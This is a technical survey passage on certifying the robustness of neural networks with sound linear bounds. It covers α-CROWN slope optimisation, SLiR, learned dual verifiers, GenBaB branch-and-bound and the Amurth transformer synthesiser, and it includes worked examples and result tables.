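Zhang, Wu and colleagues report improvements of up to 251% in certified bounds on non-negative networks. That figure is the increase in the standard deviation of the certified radius across images, which they treat as a sign that a method responds to differences between images. They measured it against DeepCert on a tanh network for MNIST with layers of 700 neurons, where the average radius rose by 171%, from 0.0016 to 0.0044. The largest gain in average radius was 208%, over RobustVerifier on another tanh network. Gains were much smaller elsewhere, at about 1% on some convolutional CIFAR networks.

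NeWise's guarantee does not cover ordinary networks, which mix positive and negative weights. On 11 such convolutional networks, NeWise's lines gave a larger average radius than all three competitors, with gains over DeepCert from 0.6% to 36%. On nine fully connected networks, they did 5% to 12% worse than DeepCert and VeriNet. Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be closer to monotone because neurons in a layer share their weights. They conclude that, for fully connected networks with mixed weights, the only practical way to find the best rule is to try them.

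### Slope optimisation

A verifier can try many lines automatically if it has a family of lines that are all sound, such as the lower lines αx with α between 0 and 1 for a ReLU whose input interval contains zero. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made α a free variable for each such ReLU and tuned all the slopes together by gradient descent on the output bound. The method is now called α-CROWN.

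It works in four steps:

1. Set every slope by a simple rule, such as the 0-or-1 rule in DeepPoly and CROWN.
2. Run back-substitution and compute the output bound. For an input box this has a closed formula.
3. Compute how the bound changes with each slope, using the same automatic differentiation that trains neural networks.
4. Move each slope a little in the direction that tightens the bound, reset any slope that has left [0, 1] to the nearest end of that range, and go back to step 2.

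For y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x, the search starts at α = 0, where the bound is α − 0.5 and rises by 1 for each unit of α. Five steps of size 0.1 reach α = 0.5, where the bound equals the exact minimum. With steps of size 0.2, α goes to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6. At 0.6 the lowest point has moved to x = −2, where the bound falls by 2 for each unit of α, so the next step returns α to 0.2 and the search cycles. Its best bound is then −0.1, which is not exact, but every bound it finds is a correct lower bound.

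Tuning can't make the proof unsound, because every slope in the allowed range gives a sound line. If the search stops early, overshoots or settles on a poor solution, the only effect is a looser bound. LinSyn has to check every line with dReal, but in α-CROWN a person proves once that the whole range is sound, so the optimiser's results need no checking.

The slopes also have a meaning in linear programming. A ReLU's output z satisfies both z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x, and adding these constraints with weights 1 − α and α gives z ≥ αx, so the slope α is the weight on z ≥ x. DeepPoly keeps only one of the two constraints for each neuron. If the neurons' input intervals are fixed, the best slopes give exactly the same bound as a linear program that keeps both constraints for every neuron.

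Tuned slopes can give tighter bounds than that linear program. The program needs fixed input intervals, while in α-CROWN the intervals of later neurons depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so gradient descent tightens them too. In one test by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, the tuned bound started far below the linear program's but soon rose above it. A new linear program built from the tightened intervals gave a bound only slightly better than the tuned one.

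They used these bounds inside branch-and-bound, which splits a problem into cases, such as one ReLU being positive or negative, until the verifier can settle each case. On three CIFAR networks, their verifier was about 4, 10 and 20 times as fast as the best one that relied on linear programs. On the deepest network, it averaged 82 seconds per property and failed to finish 1.6% of properties within an hour, compared with 1,846 seconds and 18.4% for the other verifier. Part of the speedup comes from running back-substitution on a GPU, which can handle hundreds of cases at once.

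### What tuning costs and where it falls short

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* reports that T steps of tuning take T full backward passes, and that DeepPoly is the special case T = 0.

Verifiers therefore tend to use it only where faster methods fail. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a typical sequence, in which each image is tested with interval arithmetic, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and finally branch-and-bound with a limit of 400 seconds.

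The number of variables also grows, because the slopes that give the best lower bound on an output may differ from those that give the best upper bound. According to *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, α-CROWN keeps a set of slopes for each bound and optimises the two sets separately.

Using a tighter bound can also help more than tuning slopes. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) presents a tighter bound for softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions in a transformer's attention layers. Its verifier, Vertex-CROWN, does no tuning. On small attention blocks, it matched or beat α-CROWN in most settings and took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 for α-CROWN. α-CROWN did better on a block with a skip connection and small input changes, where tuning the slopes could help more. The skip connection gives that block the same structure as the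 ReLU(x) − 0.5x example.

The method also needs a family of sound lines. For a sigmoid, CROWN's case analysis provides this family, which consists of the tangents that touch the curve within the allowed range. For a new function, someone must first derive the family. Kern and colleagues have since found how to construct a sound line of any slope for arbitrary functions of one variable. Akinwande and colleagues similarly construct planes of any slope for functions of several variables, and gradient descent can then tune them.

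### Two numbers for a whole sigmoid network

α-CROWN gives every neuron its own variable. König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, went the other way and controlled all the tangents in a network with two numbers, a starting point s and a multiplier ψ.

Suppose a sigmoid neuron's input interval [l, u] contains zero, and its upper line is the tangent to the sigmoid at some point d ≥ 0. The sigmoid is concave for x ≥ 0, so the tangent is at or above the curve there. For x < 0 the sigmoid is convex, so the line's height above the curve is smallest at l or 0. The tangent is already at or above the curve at 0, so it is sound if it is also at or above the curve at l, which takes one comparison to check.

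The procedure starts at d = s and multiplies d by ψ until the tangent at d is sound. On [−2, 2], upper tangents are sound from d = 0.917 onward. With s = 0.5 and ψ = 1.5, the procedure tries 0.5 and 0.75 and stops at 1.125. With ψ = 1.1, it stops at 0.974. A small multiplier therefore gives lines close to the steepest sound tangent, while a large one tends to give flatter lines. The procedure finds lower lines the same way on the negative side. CROWN's own rule instead uses binary search to bring the touching point as close to zero as it can.

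If l is positive, every tangent at a positive point is sound, so the published procedure accepts s immediately, whatever the interval. This probably explains why König and colleagues found tuned touching points clustered around particular values, while CROWN's were more spread out.

SMAC, a general tool for tuning an algorithm's settings, chooses s and ψ. It fits a random forest to the pairs of settings it has already tried, uses the forest to predict the results of other pairs, and picks a promising one to try next. SMAC maximizes the lower bound on the network's output, which must be positive for a proof. It searches s between 0.01 and 2 and ψ between 1.01 and 3, with 150 trials for each image, and each trial is a complete verification run with new lines.

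König and colleagues used convolutional networks for CIFAR and MNIST and a fully connected CIFAR network with six layers of 500 neurons, all trained to resist attacks. They tested each one on the first 100 test images with four sizes of pixel change. The table shows six of the 16 settings, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Network | Pixel change | Average output bound: CROWN | Average output bound: tuned | Images certified: CROWN | Images certified: tuned |
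|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, convolutional, sigmoid | 0.0313 | −15.611 | −5.506 | 0 | 1 |
| CIFAR, convolutional, sigmoid | 0.0078 | −0.709 | −0.702 | 29 | 31 |
| CIFAR, fully connected, sigmoid | 0.0039 | −6.731 | −5.915 | 5 | 8 |
| MNIST, convolutional, sigmoid | 0.06 | −0.110 | −0.070 | 54 | 54 |
| CIFAR, convolutional, tanh | 0.0157 | −44.504 | −33.723 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR, convolutional, tanh | 0.0039 | −2.299 | −2.259 | 15 | 16 |

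König and colleagues report an average improvement of 25%, but they divide each improvement by the new bound instead of the old one, which makes the first row count as 184%. Dividing by the old bounds gives an average of about 15%. Across all 16 settings, the number of certified images rose from 252 to 260. Most of the improvement is in bounds that were far below zero and stayed there, so it doesn't certify any more images. In the published MNIST results, the average bound is worse for a pixel change of 0.12 than for 0.3, although the smaller change should be easier to verify, so those two rows may have been swapped.

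For the sigmoid networks, the comparison already included α-CROWN's slope tuning, which was not available for tanh. Surprisingly, two shared numbers could improve on a separate variable for each neuron. This is probably due to the non-convexity that Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, while SMAC samples widely. But 150 complete runs per image is a large budget, and the comparison covers only the bounds, not the running times. König and colleagues suggest tuning their two numbers together with the settings of gradient descent, such as its step size.

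### Networks that predict the parameters

If every parameter value gives a sound bound, the values can come from any source, including an inaccurate neural network. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to different parameters, the dual variables of an optimisation problem.

The method starts from the equations that link one layer to the next. Instead of enforcing an equation, it adds a penalty, which is a number λ times the equation's error. In the example, z = ReLU(x) and y = z − 0.5x. For any λ, the verifier can minimise

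z − 0.5x + λ(ReLU(x) − z)

with x anywhere in [−2, 1] and z anywhere in [0, 1], as if the two were unrelated. Every real pair (x, z) is among the candidates and has a penalty of zero, so the result can never exceed the true minimum of y. This holds for every λ:

- With λ = 0 the two variables are independent, and the bound is −0.5, the same as interval arithmetic gives.
- With λ = 1 the z terms cancel, and the bound is the exact minimum, 0.
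- With λ = 2 the bound is −1, which is loose but correct.

Slopes in α-CROWN must stay between 0 and 1, while λ can be any real number. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) had introduced this formulation and searched for good values of λ with an iterative optimiser, separately for each input. The search is convex when the neurons' intervals are fixed, but it is too slow to repeat for every example during training.

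Dvijotham and colleagues trained a second network, which they call the verifier, to predict all the λ values from the classifier's activations and the correct label. They trained the two networks together, the classifier to label images correctly and be easy to verify, and the verifier to predict values that give tight bounds. Computing a bound then takes one pass through the verifier network instead of an optimisation.

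They measured the verified error, the share of test images for which the method can't rule out a wrong label. On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, this error was 4.44%, compared with 5.82% for an earlier method by Kolter and Wong. Training took 20 minutes instead of five hours, on a slightly faster GPU. On CIFAR, with changes of up to 0.03, the verified error was 73%. This was high but, as far as they knew, the first result below 100%.

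Much of this comes from training the classifier to be verifiable, and less from the predictions. Dvijotham and colleagues also trained classifiers with every λ fixed at zero, which amounts to interval arithmetic. These classifiers had verified errors of 5.00% on MNIST, 45.9% on a dataset of house numbers and 72.2% on CIFAR, compared with 4.44%, 41.5% and 70.8% using the best predicted values of λ.

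The learned verifier resembles Paulsen and Wang's example-guided generator, which also uses a small network to predict a parameter. Their predicted tangent points needed a long soundness proof, while a predicted λ needs none. However, their generator works for any network with the same activation function, while a learned verifier is specific to the classifier it was trained with.

Later work mostly improved the optimisation for each problem. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) gives a different dual for ReLU networks that provably yields bounds at least as tight from the same dual variables. A verifier built on it was about as fast as Xu, Zhang and colleagues' on the hardest properties of their smallest network, and almost three times slower on the deepest network. Some branch-and-bound verifiers now use learning for a different decision, with a trained network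 choosing which ReLU to split. A bad choice makes the verifier slower but not unsound.

Attempts to predict the slopes themselves seem rare. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) still describes α-CROWN as running gradient descent from scratch for each problem. A network that predicted good starting slopes could save some of the T passes, and its errors would be harmless for the same reason as in Dvijotham and colleagues' work.

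## SLiR: a sound bound for any slope, obtained by shifting

SLiR (Shifting-based Linear Relaxations), which Kern and colleagues presented in June 2026, uses one formula to produce the family of sound lines that slope tuning needs. For an activation function f, an input interval [l, u] and any slope m, the upper line is

mx + b(m), where b(m) is the maximum of f(x) − mx over all x in [l, u].

The line mx + b(m) is sound because b(m) is the maximum of f(x) − mx over the interval, so f(x) ≤ mx + b(m) throughout. No smaller offset would work, so the line touches the curve. The lower line uses the minimum instead.

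LinSyn and SOL also shift lines, but they have to start over for every slope. SLiR tunes its slopes in 40 steps, and repeating LinSyn's run on the MNIST GELU network for each step would take about 15 hours. SLiR's contribution is a way to compute the maximum quickly enough to repeat the computation at every step.

Gradient descent also needs the derivative of the offset with respect to the slope. If f(x) − mx is largest at x*, a small increase in m lowers the offset by x* times that increase. The height of the upper line at the interval's midpoint c is mc + b(m), which therefore changes by c − x* per unit of slope. A smaller slope reduces the area when x* is to the left of the midpoint, and a larger slope reduces it when x* is to the right. SLiR uses this to find its starting lines, running 100 steps of gradient descent on the area for each interval before it starts tuning for the whole network.

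### Functions with a formula for the critical points

The maximum of f(x) − mx lies at l, at u, or at a critical point, where f′(x) = m. If that equation can be solved in closed form and has finitely many solutions in the interval, SLiR evaluates f(x) − mx at each candidate and takes the largest value.

The sigmoid is such a function. With s = σ(x), its slope is s(1 − s), so the critical points satisfy

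s = ½ ± √(¼ − m) and x = ln(s/(1 − s)).

On the interval [−1, 3.5] with slope 0.2, this gives x = ±0.962 and four candidates.

| x | σ(x) | σ(x) − 0.2x |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2689 | 0.4689 |
| −0.962 | 0.2764 | 0.4689 |
| 0.962 | 0.7236 | 0.5311 |
| 3.5 | 0.9707 | 0.2707 |

The upper line is 0.2x + 0.531 and the lower line is 0.2x + 0.271. For slope 0.2043, which LinSyn's linear program returned on the same interval, the formula gives an upper offset of 0.527. LinSyn needed a numerical search and a call to dReal to get the same offset.

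For tanh, the critical points are x = ±arctanh(√(1 − m)), where arctanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. The paper's main text misprints this as arctan, but the appendix is correct. With m = 0.5 on [−1, 2], the correct critical point is 0.881 and the upper offset is 0.266. The misprinted formula gives 0.615 and 0.240, and the resulting line is unsound because it cuts through the curve. The line can become unsound whenever a critical point is missing from the candidates, though extra candidates are harmless because they are still points on the curve.

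The appendix works out the candidates for other functions. For a piecewise linear function, checking the ends of the pieces is enough, even if it has jumps, which SOL can't handle. Sine has infinitely many critical points, but the local maxima of sin(x) − mx are 2π apart and, if m is positive, each is lower than the one before, so only the leftmost one in the interval matters. The sine rule that Shi and colleagues derived by hand for α-CROWN is more complicated. It moves each endpoint into a standard cycle of the sine, finds two tangent points by binary search, and treats intervals with a single inflection point separately.

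### One slope for both lines gives a zonotope

SLiR normally picks separate slopes for the upper and lower lines. If both lines have the same slope, the two offsets describe a zonotope bound, which verifiers such as DeepZ need. For slope 0.2 on [−1, 3.5], the sigmoid lies within

0.2x + 0.401 + 0.130ε, with ε in [−1, 1],

a band of height 0.531 − 0.271 = 0.260.

A slightly smaller slope gives a narrower band. The upper line touches the curve at 0.962 and the lower line touches it at 3.5, so lowering the slope by a small amount raises the upper offset by 0.962 times that amount and the lower offset by 3.5 times that amount.

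This continues until the slope reaches 0.156, the slope of the chord between the endpoints, where the offsets are 0.584 and 0.425 and the height is 0.159. At any smaller slope, the lower line touches the curve only at −1 and the band gets taller again, so 0.156 is the best choice. The band encloses an area of 0.716, slightly more than the 0.709 between the tightest separate lines.

For ReLU, the chord slope is u/(u − l), the same slope that DeepZ uses. For the sigmoid, the chord slope isn't always best. On [−2, 2], the chord slope of 0.190 gives a height of 0.082, while a slope of 0.204 gives 0.055.

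DeepZ's sigmoid rule uses the smaller of the slopes at the two endpoints. On [−1, 3.5] that slope is 0.028 and the band is 0.574 high, so the rule doesn't minimise the area. It does keep the neuron's output range exact, at [0.269, 0.971], whereas the band with slope 0.156 allows outputs up to 1.130.

### An envelope that the verifier builds once

GELU, Swish and Mish have no convenient formula for the critical points. For these functions, SLiR replaces the curve with straight pieces that are guaranteed to lie above it, and a second set guaranteed to lie below it. It does this once, before tuning starts:

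1. Starting from the left end, draw a chord and keep lengthening it until its distance from the curve reaches a tolerance, here 0.0001. Start the next chord there.
2. For each chord, compute a sound limit on how far the curve rises above it, and raise the chord by that amount.
3. Lower the chords in the same way to get the lower envelope.

During tuning, the upper offset for a slope m is the maximum of the upper envelope minus mx. On each straight piece of the envelope, this difference is largest at the right end if the piece has slope greater than m, and at the left end otherwise. This takes one comparison and one evaluation per piece.

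The sigmoid on [−1, 3.5] shows how this works, although it doesn't need an envelope. With just three pieces and m = 0.2, the upper envelope gives:

| Piece | Chord | Raised chord | Highest value after subtracting 0.2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0.5] | 0.236x + 0.505 | 0.236x + 0.505 | 0.522, at x = 0.5 |
| [0.5, 2] | 0.172x + 0.536 | 0.172x + 0.562 | 0.548, at x = 0.5 |
| [2, 3.5] | 0.060x + 0.761 | 0.060x + 0.775 | 0.495, at x = 2 |

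The offset is 0.548, compared with the exact 0.531. The pieces don't meet at 0.5, which is fine as long as SLiR checks both sides of the jump. At the tolerance Kern and colleagues use, the sigmoid needs roughly 40 pieces on this interval, and the offset is within a few ten-thousandths of the exact one.

Step 1 uses ordinary numerical routines without guarantees, so soundness depends on step 2. Step 2 uses Piyavskii's 1972 algorithm, which bounds the function between neighbouring samples with Lipschitz tents like the one in the section on SOL. The algorithm finds the tent with the highest peak, evaluates the function below that peak, and replaces the tent with two smaller ones. It stops when the highest peak is within 0.0001 of the function's value there, or after 1,000 rounds. The highest peak is a sound upper bound at every stage, so stopping early only loosens the envelope.

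Kern and colleagues made two changes to the tents. The first tightens the bound on the steepness of f(x) − γx, where γ is the slope of the chord. The standard method uses L + |γ|, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. But if γ is positive, f(x) − γx can rise by at most L − γ per unit moving right, because f rises by at most L while γx rises by γ. The second lets the user supply a different constant for each part of the range, because most activation functions are steep only in places.

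For the piece [0.5, 2] above, the standard method's first tent peaks at 0.853. The tighter slope lowers the peak to 0.635, and the local constant (0.235 instead of 0.25) lowers it further to 0.618. The true maximum is 0.562.

All neurons in a layer use the same envelope, which covers the range from their smallest l to their largest u. The number of calls to Piyavskii's algorithm depends on how many pieces that range needs, not on how many neurons the layer has.

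### Which slopes are worth trying

Every slope gives a sound line, but some of these lines are useless. The lower bound 0.2x + 0.271 meets the sigmoid at x = 3.5 and lies below the chord, 0.156x + 0.425, everywhere else on [−1, 3.5]. The chord is also a sound lower bound, so no network could benefit from the looser one.

Kern and colleagues prove that the useful slopes for upper lines are those between the smallest and largest slope of the upper convex hull. The same holds for lower lines and the lower hull. On [−1, 3.5], the useful slopes for the sigmoid's upper lines range from 0.028 to 0.236, while the lower hull is the chord, so only its slope is useful for lower lines. SLiR estimates the hull from sampled points and re-estimates it for each neuron at every step, because tuning tightens the intervals. A sampling error can exclude a useful slope or admit a useless one, but it can't make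 a line unsound.

The range also has to fit the optimiser's steps. For ReLU the useful slopes always run from 0 to 1. In one example with the log-log function, they run only from 0.057 to 0.125, so a single step of 0.05 crosses most of the range. When Kern and colleagues tuned the slopes directly on a CIFAR network, without any limits, the bounds became sharply worse after the first step. They therefore tune another variable θ, which can be any real number, and set

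slope = a_min + (a_max − a_min)·σ(θ),

where a_min and a_max are the ends of the useful range and σ is the sigmoid. The slope then approaches the ends of its range smoothly and never leaves it.

They removed each of these ideas in turn on six MNIST networks. The full method certified 360 of the 600 images after tuning. It certified 340 with the range given by the function's own slopes instead of the hull's, and 346 with the slopes tuned directly instead of θ. The changes to Piyavskii's algorithm made less difference. Without either of them the total was 356.

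### Results on fifteen networks

Kern and colleagues built SLiR into auto_LiRPA and compared it with α-CROWN, LinSyn, SOL and the example-guided generator. Twelve of the networks are convolutional ones that Paulsen and Wang trained on MNIST and CIFAR, with one network per dataset for each of six activation functions. The tests use the same 100 images and pixel changes as before, and tuning takes 20 steps for each side of the output bounds. The next table shows the number of images certified. "Best earlier synthesis" is the highest count among those of LinSyn, SOL and the example-guided generator that support the function.

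| Network | α-CROWN, tuned | Best earlier synthesis | SLiR, before tuning | SLiR, tuned | Images that survived an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AtanSq | 3 | 16 | 18 | 25 | 88 |
| MNIST, GELU | 70 | 73 | 72 | 75 | 92 |
| MNIST, LiSHT | 9 | 11 | 81 | 86 | 95 |
| MNIST, log-log | – | 24 | 23 | 32 | 85 |
| MNIST, Mish | 6 | 28 | 63 | 66 | 92 |
| MNIST, Swish | 47 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 86 |
| CIFAR, AtanSq | 3 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 59 |
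| CIFAR, GELU | 14 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 60 |
| CIFAR, LiSHT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| CIFAR, log-log | – | 27 | 26 | 28 | 39 |
| CIFAR, Mish | 1 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 60 |
| CIFAR, Swish | 5 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 61 |

α-CROWN's calculation produced invalid numbers on the log-log networks.

Kern and colleagues report that SLiR verifies up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods. That figure matches the result for LiSHT on MNIST, where SLiR certified 86 images and the example-guided generator certified 11. It is an outlier and depends partly on the generator's poor result, which probably has a lot to do with its coarse boxes. SLiR certified 81 of the 86 images before any tuning, so nearly all of the gain comes from computing a tight line for each interval. LinSyn and SOL do that too, but the comparison has no results for them on LiSHT.

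The gains are modest outside LiSHT and Mish, which account for 113 of the 132 images that SLiR adds to the best earlier counts on MNIST. Across the six CIFAR networks it adds four, and on Swish it certifies one fewer than SOL. Tuning adds 27 images on MNIST and five on CIFAR. Kern and colleagues suggest that the neurons' input intervals are narrower on CIFAR, which would leave less room to choose a slope.

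Tuning makes SLiR much slower. On the MNIST networks, tuned SLiR took between 4,844 and 6,940 seconds. This was 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as α-CROWN on AtanSq, GELU, LiSHT and Swish. On Mish, SLiR was faster, at 6,213 seconds against 16,172, because α-CROWN splits Mish into many elementary operations. Each operation acts as an extra layer, and the time for back-substitution grows with the square of the depth. Before tuning, SLiR needs several minutes per network, while α-CROWN usually needs less than ten seconds on MNIST. For GELU on MNIST, tuning raised the number of images SLiR certified from 72 to 75 and its running time from 647 seconds to 5,794. SOL certified 73 in 100 seconds, on a different computer.

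The other three networks are for MNIST and have six layers of 500 neurons. One uses sigmoid activations, one tanh and one ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and e^x − 1 otherwise. All three activations have closed-form critical points, so Kern and colleagues could run SLiR both with the exact formulas and with envelopes.

| Activation | α-CROWN: before / after tuning | SLiR, envelope: before / after tuning | SLiR, exact: before / after tuning |
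|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 27 / 33 | 29 / 31 | 29 / 33 |
| Tanh | 10 / 20 | 16 / 21 | 16 / 21 |
| ELU | – | 62 / 64 | 62 / 64 |

With the envelope, the method verified two fewer images on the sigmoid network, and its time on the tanh network rose from 4,953 to 11,364 seconds. The exact version took about 5,000 seconds on all three networks, while α-CROWN took 3,185 seconds on the sigmoid network and 3,579 on the tanh network. On the sigmoid network, the general method verified only as many images as the hand-written one and took longer.

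SLiR more clearly reduces human effort. For the single-variable activation functions that both tools support, α-CROWN has 1,340 lines of code and SLiR has 154. Adding a function to SLiR requires either a formula for the function's critical points or a Lipschitz constant, such as 1.13 for GELU.

### Hand-written bounds for GELU and tanh

α-CROWN has hand-written, tunable rules for both GELU and tanh, and SLiR beat them from the start. Before tuning it certified eight more images than α-CROWN on the MNIST GELU network and six more on the tanh network. In one tanh example, α-CROWN's starting lines enclose an area of 7.48 and SLiR's enclose 4.54.

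Shi and colleagues describe the GELU rule. If the interval contains zero, the upper line is the chord. The lower line is a tangent, and two binary searches find the range of points where it may touch the curve.

When the interval [l, u] contains zero, the chord in this rule is the tightest possible linear upper bound. GELU(x) is x·Φ(x), and Φ increases from 0 to 1, so GELU(x) is at most Φ(l)x between l and 0 and at most Φ(u)x between 0 and u. These two lines touch the curve at l and u and meet at the origin, where the slope increases, so the chord from l to u lies above them both. Any looseness must therefore come from the choice of lower tangent, or from intervals on one side of zero, where the rule treats GELU like a sigmoid.

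Experts are still improving the rule by hand. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) presents a new one with more cases and three tunable tangent points, one for the lower line and two for the upper. Its starting lines are significantly tighter than those of Shi and colleagues. Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber had already derived envelopes for GELU and Swish by hand, for use in global optimisation, in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions* (2022).

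Hand-written rules can also be wrong. LeanDojo's *GELU Operator Bounds* documents a GELU rule for the proof assistant Lean and warns that its estimates are "not unconditional enclosure theorems". The description of the rule swaps the two lines, giving the chord as the upper bound where the curve is concave and the tangent as the upper bound where it is convex. In both cases the line lies below the curve. This mistake can't happen in SLiR, because the maximum determines which line goes where.

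### Functions of two variables

SLiR covers only functions of one variable, which leaves out the products in LSTMs and the attention layers of transformers. The formula would still work with more inputs, since the offset for a plane is the maximum of f minus the plane over a box, and the same argument proves the bound sound. The envelope is harder to extend, because 40 pieces along each axis become 1,600 for two inputs.

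Products are simpler to handle because they have a family of planes that needs no search. The rule for y·z has two lower planes, each exact along two adjacent edges of the rectangle. Shi and colleagues take a weighted average of the two, as PROVER does with its planes, and tune the weight, α, between 0 and 1.

### Splitting the interval

On the CIFAR GELU network, 60 images survive the attack and SLiR certifies 21. Some of the other 39 may not be robust, but tuning the slopes added only one image, so better slopes alone are unlikely to settle many of them. One alternative is to split the neurons' input intervals, as the verifier GenBaB does. For the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], the tightest lines enclose an area of 0.71. Splitting the interval at 1.25 reduces the total area to 0.12.

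Splitting is standard for ReLU, where a cut at zero makes the linear bounds on both parts exact. GenBaB extends splitting to general nonlinear functions, using a precomputed table of splitting points for intervals between −5 and 5. Preparing the table takes one to two minutes for a function of one variable. For the two-variable functions in LSTMs and transformers, it takes about 12 minutes and the table takes up 800 megabytes.

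GenBaB must also choose which neuron to split. A full back-substitution for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates the effect of each split instead. During the first verification run, it stores linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's input. For each candidate, it updates the lines just after that neuron and then uses the stored bounds to go straight to the input.

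Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR images that CROWN couldn't certify and an attack couldn't break, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. In the table, 4×100 means four layers of 100 neurons. The baseline is the same verifier with tuned lines and no splits.

| CIFAR network | Tuned lines only | With GenBaB |
|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4×100 | 4 | 60 |
| GELU, 4×100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4×500 | 27 | 39 |
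| Sigmoid, 4×100 | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh, 6×100 | 6 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, one layer, three attention heads | 1 | 49 |

The transformer had only 67 images that were neither too easy nor impossible. Splitting helped less on the larger and deeper networks. On a nine-layer MNIST sigmoid network, it certified no extra images because the initial bounds were too loose.

GenBaB can use any sound lines, so it would work with SLiR's. An envelope that is sound over a layer's whole range stays sound on every part of a split interval, so SLiR wouldn't have to rebuild it. Kern and colleagues didn't test the combination, and they compared SLiR with α-CROWN without splitting, so it is unclear whether SLiR's better GELU lines would still help after GenBaB split the intervals.

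### Bounds on several neurons at once

Bounds remain somewhat loose even when a verifier chooses the best lines for each neuron. In the small ReLU network from the first section, y = max(0, x3) + max(0, x4), with x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2. The best upper lines give y ≤ 3, though the true maximum is 2. At x1 = x2 = 1, x3 is 2 and x4 is 0, so the second ReLU outputs 0. Its upper line allows 1, because a sound line must be at least 0 at x4 = −2 and at least 2 at x4 = 2.

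A bound that covers both neurons together removes the error. For inputs in [−1, 1], |x3| + |x4| is at most 2, which gives the exact bound max(0, x3) + max(0, x4) ≤ 2. Shmuel and Katz call the limit on single-neuron bounds the convex relaxation barrier. *PRIMA* (2021) gets past it by computing approximate convex hulls for small groups of neurons with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or maximum activations.

*Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) extends this approach to general activation functions, including GELU. Its method, WraAct, adds linear constraints that replace the curved function with functions made of two straight pieces, whose hulls are easier to enclose. The paper reports that WraAct was on average 400 times faster than the best earlier method for general functions, and 150 times more precise by the paper's measure. On a test of 100 images, WraAct raised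 the number verified from under 10 with single-neuron bounds to over 40, up to 20 more than PRIMA. It can handle groups of up to eight inputs in ten seconds.

Kern and colleagues point out that WraAct doesn't support slope tuning. Hulls for every group of neurons also take a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz compute joint bounds for only a few neurons, which they pick with the kind of heuristics used to decide where to split. The rest of the network keeps tunable single-neuron lines. Adding this method to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49% more queries in 17% less time. *Support Triangle Machine* (2025) instead turns existing single-neuron bounds into multi-neuron ones, so it might be able to start from automatically synthesised lines.

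## Synthesis for any numerical domain: program search, trained networks and gradient guidance

The methods so far all produce linear bounds for a nonlinear function of one or two variables. Researchers in program analysis have aimed for a synthesiser that accepts any operation and any abstract domain. They work out, without running a program, which values its variables can take, and they need a transformer for every operation of the programming language in every domain they use. Their experiments are on ordinary software, not neural networks, but a network verifier could borrow some of the ideas.

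### Amurth: a language and two checks

*Synthesizing Abstract Transformers* (Kalita, Muduli and colleagues, 2021) presents the tool Amurth. The user supplies definitions of the operation and the domain, along with a small programming language for writing the transformer. Amurth returns the transformer as a program in that language.

Suppose the operation is the absolute value |x| and the domain is intervals of integers. The language contains the endpoints l and u of the input interval, 0, ±∞, addition, subtraction, multiplication, minimum and maximum. Amurth's answer is the interval

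[max(0, l, −u), max(−l, u)].

On [−3, 4] this gives [0, 4], and on [−9, −5] it gives [5, 9], both exact.

Amurth gets there by alternating between two checks. Each one adds an example that the next candidate has to satisfy.

- **Soundness:** a solver searches for a value that the operation can really produce from some input interval but that the candidate's output leaves out. The next candidate must include it.
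- **Precision:** the solver searches for a value that the candidate's output includes, but that another program in the language leaves out while satisfying every example so far. The next candidate must exclude it.

With the soundness check alone, the search could end at [−∞, ∞], which is sound but useless. The paper describes a run in which the soundness check finds that the output for [5, 5] must include 5, and the next candidate is [l, ∞]. The precision check then finds that the output for [1, 6] need not include 10, and the next candidate is [0, l + u]. This candidate is still unsound because it gives an empty interval on [−3, 1]. The search stops when neither check finds anything new.

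The precision check can produce wrong examples, because it compares the candidate with programs that may themselves be unsound. For example, on the input [−15, −11], the output of the candidate [l, ∞] includes 12. The program [l, u] excludes 12, so Amurth may record it as a value to leave out, even though |−12| = 12. (The paper's own illustration uses 2, which the correct output, [11, 15], does exclude.) When examples conflict, Amurth keeps all soundness examples and drops as few precision examples as it can.

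The final program is sound, and no other sound program in the language is strictly more precise. Amurth always finishes if the language is finite, so Kalita and colleagues limited the nesting depth of expressions, to three levels in almost all their tests. A higher limit might yield a tighter transformer, but the search would take longer.

They synthesised 57 transformers for 15 operations on text and integers, in times from 4 seconds to 33 minutes. They compared these with hand-written transformers in two existing analysers and found that four of the hand-written ones were unsound. One of the analysers describes a set of strings by the characters every string must contain and those it may contain. Its rule for "trim", which removes spaces from both ends of a string, left both lists unchanged. So if every string contained a space, the analyser still listed the space as required after trimming,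 although trimming "  abc  " leaves none.

For the harder operations, Amurth needed more than a language. To get a transformer for exclusive-or on signed integers, Kalita and colleagues gave Amurth a program with two gaps to fill. The program splits each interval at zero, loops over the pairs of pieces and joins the results. They also supplied helper functions that compute the smallest and largest results of other bitwise operations. The program is in effect a template, like the endpoint and tangent formulas for activation functions, but longer.

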